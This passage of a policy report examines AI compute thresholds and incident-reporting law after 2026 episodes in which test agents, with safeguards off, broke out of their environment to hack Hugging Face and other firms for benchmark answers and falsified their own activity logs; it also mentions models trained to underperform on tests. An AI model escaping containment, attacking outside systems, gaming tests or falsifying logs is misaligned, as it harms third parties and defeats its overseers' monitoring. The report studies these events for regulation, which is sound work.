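If an open-weight developer matched the model after six and a half months, it would need about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the slower rate and 2.2 × 10^25 at the faster one. The lower threshold would cover that training run at either rate, but the higher one would cover it only at the slower rate, and barely. These rates describe general ability, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate.

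Training compute can still serve as a first filter, which is part of the role its defenders gave it in 2024. Using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues propose, is more realistic than expecting a fixed number to mark a fixed level of danger. Even this has become harder, because a company with better methods can now have one of the best models without one of the largest training runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot be the whole regulatory system, partly because existing thresholds ignore the compute used to run models after training.

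Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter includes, but nothing requires anyone to test a dangerous model that it excludes. Testing models on both sides of the threshold would show how often the filter excludes dangerous ones. Running hacking tests would be cheap compared with building them, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack used about $50 of computing. Getting the compute figures would be harder, because developers of models below the threshold usually have no duty to provide them.

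## July to September 2026: the first break-ins by AI models and the reporting gap

AISI's hacking tests took place on simulated networks. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them a hacking exercise, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack anyone outside it. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, and California officials said SB 53 had not required a report.

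### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could see the models' full ability. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, to get the test answers, which they had inferred might be stored there.

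A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, did the rest. Each model ran as many separate agents, which are copies that work through a task on their own using software tools. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

OpenAI later published a technical report that dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

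The known damage was small compared with that access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and data that the public uses. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. John Lindsay of OpenAI testified at a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). There are no reports of injuries, and neither company appears to have published an estimate of the cost.

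Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face of the likely connection the next day, and announced its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. By early July, agents had taken over an internal software service and overloaded it. Staff took the service offline on 5 July, repaired it, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

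Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it handled the problem. The public therefore has a fairly detailed account of what the models did, but much less information about what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

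### Break-ins at other companies

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the Assembly hearing that an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, although the model's instructions stated that it had no connection. The organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test. Guru testified that the models used very basic techniques and that no customer data was affected. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

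Meta disclosed within days of Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, the first known case involving Google's AI. Meta and Google confirmed the break-ins but have published much less about them than OpenAI and Anthropic have about theirs.

Three cases in 141,000 logs is about one in 47,000, but this is not the chance that a connected model will break into something, because most of those tests probably had no open connection to the internet. There is also no way to tell how many cases other developers have missed or kept quiet. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Comparing developers by their number of known incidents would therefore penalise the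 ones that search their logs and publish the results.

### Which condition of SB 53 failed

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told the August hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but did not say which threshold.

Snow was referring to earlier remarks by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, in which she had mentioned two thresholds. She had said it was no secret that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, which suggests she meant the one for compute. She had also complained that the law counts a loss of control only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. After Snow's answer, she listed the compute, spending, casualty and damage thresholds and asked whether the state could learn enough under a law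 with those limits. Snow replied that his office was still evaluating the thresholds.

The office's later statement to Mission Local is clearer. A spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which concerns the kind of incident, not the size of the model. Snow had also described the models as frontier AI systems, and his office had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the break-ins, which suggests it thought the law covered them.

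So the unmet condition was most likely the definition of a critical safety incident. The compute threshold could be a second reason, since OpenAI does not appear to have published either model's training compute, but nothing the state has said shows that officials relied on it. The revenue test is irrelevant because every frontier developer must report incidents.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of SB 53's four categories of incident require actual harm. Bauer-Kahan somewhat overstated the requirement, because a single injury is enough when a developer loses control of a model. But stealing credentials from a server would not meet even that threshold, because it injures nobody.

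The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena take its requirements one at a time:

- **Deception.** When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation later found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, so this requirement now looks easier to meet.
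- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill and not to tempt models into deceiving OpenAI.
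- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest requirement to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

The last requirement is less clear than they suggest. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control, and this incident involved both. But there was no sign of damage on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A careful company lawyer could have decided either way, and the company makes the first decision about whether to report.

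The deception category is also easy to overlook. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), leaves it out, describing reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena object that California's law requires developers to report an incident only if it has already been shown to involve both deception and greater risk, but the state needs the report to work out whether it involved either. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed security, whether or not anyone was hurt. They note that a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary, far less than OpenAI chose to publish. New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same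 words as California, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January 2027.

Other laws still applied. On 3 August, 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it, and he seeks penalties and changes to the company's practices. That law has no compute threshold, so he does not have to prove how much computing went into either model. But a lawsuit comes months after the event, too late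 to replace an incident report, which is supposed to arrive in time for the state to respond.

### The incident under EU law

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the incident under the Act, and notes that the company disclosed it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An incident can count as serious under the Act with far fewer than 50 casualties.

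Herbosch also argues that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. This could happen in at least two ways. First, a break-in by a model below the EU's compute threshold could go unreported unless the Commission had designated that model. Second, the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but the prototype was not and never would have been. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the break-in.

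That matters because developers are likely to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena therefore want reporting rules to focus on models that the public cannot yet use. They add that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. If American officials signed such an agreement, they could learn from the Commission about an incident at a San Francisco company.

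### Second thoughts in California

In July, just after the break-in, Scott Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though unfinished. By September he was calling the veto of his first bill, SB 1047, a mistake. He told Mission Local that people had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He also believed that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

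He may be right. SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The definition did not require anyone to be injured or the model to deceive anyone. But without OpenAI's figures, nobody outside the company can say whether either model met the bill's compute and cost thresholds. The state would also have had to decide whether stealing test answers made a critical harm more likely, and a similar question makes SB 53's fourth category so uncertain.

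It is harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test run in June and decided not to. The ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied to a prototype that stayed inside the company. Yearly audits might have done more, because an auditor might well have asked who had the authority to halt a test and under what conditions they would do so. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that mandatory audits and required further precautions could have helped prevent this kind of loss of control.

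Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still prefers federal regulation. Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from his office, announced the state's next steps in November.

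OpenAI also changed its position, asking California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their own systems better throughout development. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

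The word "could" is an improvement because it would cover near misses as well as incidents that hurt someone. The rest of the definition is narrow and closely fits the incident OpenAI had already disclosed. The table compares the current law with OpenAI's wording, assuming that wording also became the test for reporting. The last case is hypothetical.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53 now? | Under OpenAI's wording? |
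|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes, if the models count as frontier models |
| A break-in by an Anthropic model that is not a frontier model | No | No |
| Agents taking over a service on OpenAI's own network, as they did before the break-in | Probably not | Doubtful, since no other organisation's data was at stake |
| A human thief copying a model's weights, with nobody hurt | No | No, because the model did nothing |

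The third row matters most for prevention. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its internal service, the state might have heard about it before the agents reached Hugging Face, but only if the deadline had been a few days instead of the present 15. The agents had taken over the service by 26 June, OpenAI's staff found the evidence on 5 July, and the break-in began on 11 July.

### What the break-ins are evidence of

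The incidents showed that a model can attack a stranger's computers without anyone directing it. Opponents of SB 1047 can no longer call its harms entirely theoretical, as they did in 2024. Hugging Face was plainly harmed, since it had an intruder in its systems and had to clean up afterwards. The models came from four of the largest developers, the kind of company that frontier-only rules target.

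The break-ins are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. The agents were looking for test answers, and what they took was worth little to anyone else. The same skills could do far more damage if turned on a hospital or a power company, and AISI's simulated attacks make that more plausible. This is still a forecast, because whether agents that can steal a code repository could also cause 50 deaths depends on what an attacker wants, what the target controls and how well it is defended.

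Industry critics attribute many of the incidents to security lapses by the developers, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). That is clearly true of Anthropic's three cases, where a contractor left a connection open. It is partly true of OpenAI's, where the models got out of an environment that was meant to be closed, but staff had seen the warnings. These lapses support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the company, since a rule about monitoring and stopping tests would apply whatever the size of the model.

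The incidents are even weaker evidence about the compute threshold. To show that models above 10^26 FLOP are more dangerous, researchers would have to give smaller models the same hacking tasks, with the same safeguards off and the same route to the internet, and find that they broke into fewer systems. Nobody appears to have done this. The largest developers run a huge number of hacking tests, so they would probably have the most accidents even if smaller models were just as likely to break into a system in any given test.

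Comparing OpenAI's two models gives some support for a link between capability and danger, because the more capable prototype did most of the damage. But OpenAI also reports that the prototype had been in training during the weeks when agents could already pass each other messages and reach the internet. That experience may have shaped its behaviour as much as its size did.

Anthropic's cases count against the compute threshold. Guru told the Assembly that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should come down now that less capable models were "also doing dangerous things". Guru may have meant only that the model was less advanced, not that it was below 10^26 FLOP. If it was below the threshold, Anthropic did not have to report it, however much damage it did, because SB 53's incident reports cover only frontier models, according to LexBlog. A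 company can therefore be required to report incidents involving its largest model but not a smaller model's break-in to a real network. This could be common, since McCandlish says most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold.

If a developer challenged a reporting duty in court, California could now point to actual break-ins, which would help it show more than a hypothetical harm, as the pregnancy centre case requires. The developer's best reply would be that the duty does not apply when a smaller model does the same thing.

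## The second half of 2026: proposals to move the line and set a standard of proof

California's SB 53 does not let an official order a developer to stop using a model. After the break-ins, politicians in California and Washington began to seriously discuss giving officials that power. Wrongly shutting down a leading model could cost its developer most of its income, so the new proposals had to address how much an official must prove before acting against a particular model, a question that disclosure laws could mostly avoid.

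### California moves beyond disclosure

Newsom gave his reasons for a review in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. He cited several apparent attempts to create biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. When he vetoed SB 1047, he had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading. He could now cite events, but none of them showed that large models were more dangerous than small ones.

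The order put no new duties on developers. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, to audit them periodically
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file
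- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the recent ones.

Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the kill switch.

The wider definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. To be sure of hearing about cases like the one involving Anthropic's less advanced model, the legislature would also have to change which models the duty covers.

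On 18 November the Governor of California announced the agency's recommendations, which four outside experts had advised on. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", which would also undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

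Because SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own danger thresholds, "all AI companies" may only mean that every company the law already covers would have to meet the same minimum. If the phrase is meant literally, the proposal would end the frontier-only approach, and a three-person firm adapting a free model would need outside testing at every stage. That would address Newsom's earlier complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models, but it would cost far more and require better evidence about those models.

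None of the recommendations listed in the announcement mentions the compute threshold. That number has its own yearly review, by California's Department of Technology.

How much proof a shutdown would take depends on how the legislature defines an emergency. An attack by agents on a hospital's network would clearly qualify. The warning signs at OpenAI are a harder case, because the agents had escaped containment but had not yet hurt anyone outside the company. If the definition required harm to be under way, the state could not have acted until Hugging Face's servers were under attack. Including a failure of containment in the definition would have let the state act earlier, but it might also have stopped some tests that posed no danger to outsiders.

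The cap on self-improvement would be based almost entirely on a forecast, because no developer has reported a model that designs its successors unaided. All of these ideas need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Independent verification will also take time to set up, since his order gives the agency until May 2027 just to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet.

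A week before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies disclose how they manage risk, officials check what they say, and the results inform later laws. Singer and his co-authors think the past year's incidents turned hypothetical risks into documented ones, and they want the state to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

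They also list "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices facing California. Officials have limited discretion over that choice because the statute fixes both thresholds. They can decide how to count compute or which affiliates' revenue to include, but they cannot extend the policies to a company that is clearly below either threshold.

Several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the state office that receives incident reports. Their advice may still be good, but a system that depends on independent verifiers will be hard to staff if experts keep moving to the companies and agencies involved.

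### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to back the bill. She was therefore responding to a dangerous ability, before the public knew of any break-in.

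Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a company from deploying a risky model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. These evaluators would have to meet set standards and obtain a licence, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

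Government testers could supply evidence too. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the June draft would have given a legal footing and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models whose developers volunteer them. This matters for the burden of proof because an agency that can run its own tests can determine what a particular model does, the kind of finding the financial regulators lacked when they designated MetLife. Without its own testers, an agency has to rely on the developer or someone the developer has hired.

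In exchange, the bill would override state frontier AI laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, though not laws on child safety. The thresholds those three states share would then no longer apply unless Congress adopted them. Congress has no settled model to copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that existing frameworks agree more about what to require than about whom to cover. SB 1047, for example, would have put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers.

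Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been negotiating a competitor to the House bill. Sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. It is opposed by Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups, who want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

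### Anthropic's framework and the leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The company describes the draft as a legislative version of its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals from June.

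The two differ most in what the government must show before it blocks a model. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a range of options, and under one of them an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
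4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

Only the last of these grounds requires anyone to find that a model is dangerous. Under the others, the agency could seek to stop a developer from releasing further models because the developer had not supplied trustworthy evidence.

The leaked draft leaves out this part of the framework. It would allow blocking only for a very serious and imminent danger.

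| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evidence, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse | Biological weapons, hacking and loss of control |
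| Who assesses the danger | The developer or its evaluator | The Commerce Department makes its own case, and a court decides |
| Evaluators | Published standards, with licences and random assignment as options | They certify themselves and register with Commerce |
| Effect on state law | Override only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

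The framework would also have lawmakers count any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, which would close one of the gaps in SB 53. But the framework copies California's wording on deception, so it would also have left unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What an official would have to prove

Under the draft, an evaluator who finds an imminent danger has 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce cannot block the model itself. It has to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia, and no other federal department or official may suspend a model. The conditions reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, leave the department with four things to establish:

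- **Cause.** The danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Size.** It threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- **Foreseeability.** Someone could reasonably have expected it.
- **Imminence.** It is close at hand.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to the text Hashim quotes. American judges normally give weight to an agency's findings on technical facts, but this one would have to decide afresh whether, say, a virology test was convincing. The judge would also have to consider the burden the order would place on the developer, its users and the public.

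The break-in at Hugging Face would be too small to meet the draft's conditions. As 陈 (2026) points out in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, no incident disclosed so far would meet them. Commerce would also struggle to show that a much worse attack by the same agents was imminent.

Suppose instead that an evaluator finds that a new model can take a novice through every step of making a dangerous virus, and that the developer plans to release it in a week. Cause and size are easy to show, and the danger is foreseeable, but imminence is harder to show. An attack might be a year away, since somebody must decide to try it, buy the materials and do the laboratory work. Commerce probably loses if "imminent" means that the harm itself must be near, but it has a strong case if the word means that the last chance to prevent the harm is near. The case is strongest if the developer plans to let people download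 the parameters, because no court order could get them back.

Federal workplace safety law takes something like the second approach. It lets the government go to court over a danger that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. Congress could define imminence the same way for AI. Without a definition, the outcome might depend on which judge heard the first case.

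The size condition also produces odd results when the probabilities differ. Take two invented models:

Model A: 0.01 × 100,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths

Model B: 0.90 × 40 deaths = 36 expected deaths

The draft would never let Commerce block Model B, although regulators recall cars and medicines over far fewer than 40 deaths. Model A's expected harm is much greater, but a judge might well find that a 1 percent chance is not an imminent risk. In the leaded petrol case, the court let the Environmental Protection Agency weigh probability and severity together. The draft as reported instead sets a minimum for the harm and asks separately whether it is imminent.

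This is a heavier burden than the one in the Benzene case, where the Supreme Court required a significant risk from long-term exposure but did not ask whether anyone would fall ill soon. A heavier burden has some justification, because withdrawing a model is more drastic than lowering an exposure limit. But the government would usually have to meet it before release, when it has only test results and forecasts.

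### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Hashim argues that the draft might leave the government less able to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Nathan Calvin of Encode reaches the same conclusion because the draft would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. That would remove one existing way to get a suspension order, while the draft would make the federal way very narrow.

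Calvin also objects that the judge must weigh the harm of blocking a model but is not told to weigh the harm of leaving it alone. This is partly right. Commerce must prove the danger before the judge weighs anything, but a risk to 60 people and a risk to 60 million both pass that test, and the text does not tell the judge to treat them differently when weighing.

Other critics doubt the evidence Commerce would receive. The developer may pay its evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and evaluators need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic warns of the same "evaluator shopping" in its own framework and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe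 model. Nat Purser of AVERI thinks a law that overrides state law should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

Anthropic has a reason to fear a looser standard. In the summer of 2026, the government imposed export controls that shut down two of its most advanced models, after a series of rushed phone calls between officials and company executives. An agency that can act that way doesn't have to prove anything beforehand, and it might use the power to punish a company it dislikes. The June framework suggests requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and giving developers a fast appeal, which is a fairer answer than a very high standard of proof.

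Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He conceded that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed", but defended a meaningful test in court because the power to halt a model could be abused. He said the aim was quick action in an emergency, similar to how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He also promised to rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut a model down.

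Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, uses the same comparison with workplace dangers to argue against him. Under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and the two sides argue afterwards. He wants the same for AI because some mistakes with advanced models could be permanent. This is compatible with another option in Anthropic's framework, which would let an agency impose a temporary remedy when harm is imminent. The remedy would end unless a court upheld it within a set period. A wrongly blocked company would then lose weeks of sales instead of its product, which makes it easier to accept action on weaker evidence.

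Cimino answered that the figures for the size of the harm came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. California's disclosure law does use nearly the same figures, but it uses them to determine which risks a developer must assess and describe, while the draft made them part of the test for a ban. California does not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before it can ask for a report.

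He also said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. It is unclear how that fits with a ban on any other official suspending a model. The summer's export controls had much the same effect as a suspension, and Anthropic would presumably argue that the new law ruled out a repeat.

### Whether 10^25 FLOP would reach start-ups

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the draft's compute threshold the day after the leak. He thought some of the draft's ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb the cost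 of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Anthropic says the threshold would reach only large developers. The June framework supports this: it covers a company only if it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Chen counts five companies that meet both conditions today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

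Hypothetical companies show how this differs from the heavier duties in SB 53, which apply only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million.

| Invented company | Largest training run (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | SB 53's heavier duties | June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | No | No |
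| Rich laboratory with nothing to sell | 5 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| Fast-growing maker of coding tools | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $200 million | No | Yes |
| Efficient leading developer | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $10 billion | No | Yes |

Sacks is wrong about the young start-up as long as Congress keeps the money test. If Congress kept only the compute figure, he would be largely right, because a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $700,000 by 2031 on the prices and trend Heim and Koessler cite.

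His argument about the maker of coding tools is stronger. Such a company might be only a few years old and nowhere near the frontier, yet it would owe the same duties as Google. As training gets cheaper, the compute condition will exclude fewer and fewer companies, until coverage depends almost entirely on the money test. The framework adjusts its dollar amounts for inflation but not for the growth of the AI business, so more companies will exceed them. Even so, the framework would cover far less than most of Silicon Valley.

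The framework covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, but it also leaves unclear whether that includes companies that adapt a model somebody else trained. If it does, a business could cross the compute threshold without a large training run of its own. SB 53 avoids this by counting only the compute that a developer has itself used or intends to use.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for leading models looks too high for at least one developer, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26. That is less than ten times a threshold of 10^25, and a threshold near Sacks's figure would not cover those models.

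McCandlish's impression is that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers. This is plausible, because a rival whose models are all above 10^26 FLOP would have no newly covered models. But the extra burden may be modest, since the EU already applies its stricter duties from 10^25 FLOP.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on any system of approval. The EU's new strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability has no compute threshold, so lawmakers don't have to decide whom to cover, and proof is required only after harm occurs, when a victim must show damage. That suits a faulty product that injures one person, but a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to compensate the survivors.

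### Lines that do not count operations

Legislators could instead cover any model that is no more than, say, a year behind the best one on a common set of tests. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities already compares models with the most advanced ones. A relative line like this would keep up with better algorithms and apply regardless of how much compute a developer used.

It has a serious weakness for dangers that do not depend on what other models can do. On AISI's February estimate, the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Over a year that is about a sixfold increase:

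2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

So a model a year behind the leader would manage tasks about a sixth as long. But by December 2027 such a model would be as capable as the best models of December 2026, which can break into AISI's hardest simulated network, and the rule would exempt it because a better model existed. A relative line makes much less sense if hospitals and power companies don't improve their defences as fast as the leading models improve. Developers would also find it hard to know in advance whether the law would cover their models, because that would depend on what their competitors released.

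Tested abilities are a more direct measure of danger. Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on ability, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model may fall. It already uses ability for one duty. A covered developer would have to publish a new system card, which describes a model's tests and behaviour, when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in a dangerous field or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

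The part about safeguards is useful because a compute figure doesn't show whether safeguards have been removed. But the duty would apply only to companies that had already crossed the compute and money thresholds. If a government made ability the main threshold, it would have to get small developers' models tested too. One possibility is a short, cheap test for every general-purpose model on sale, with full evaluation only for those that do well. Developers could cheat by training a model to do badly on the test, so independent testers would have to run at least some of the tests.

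OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different measure on 30 November. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The plan puts the burden of proof on developers, the opposite of Anthropic's draft, but it would be an agreement between companies rather than a law.

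Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the tester records the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculates:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

A better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

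Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in data and algorithms as well as bigger training runs. It is also closely related to the prediction errors that scaling laws describe. But nobody has shown that a given perplexity corresponds to a given danger, which is the same gap those laws had in 2023.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work with OpenAI on the idea. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

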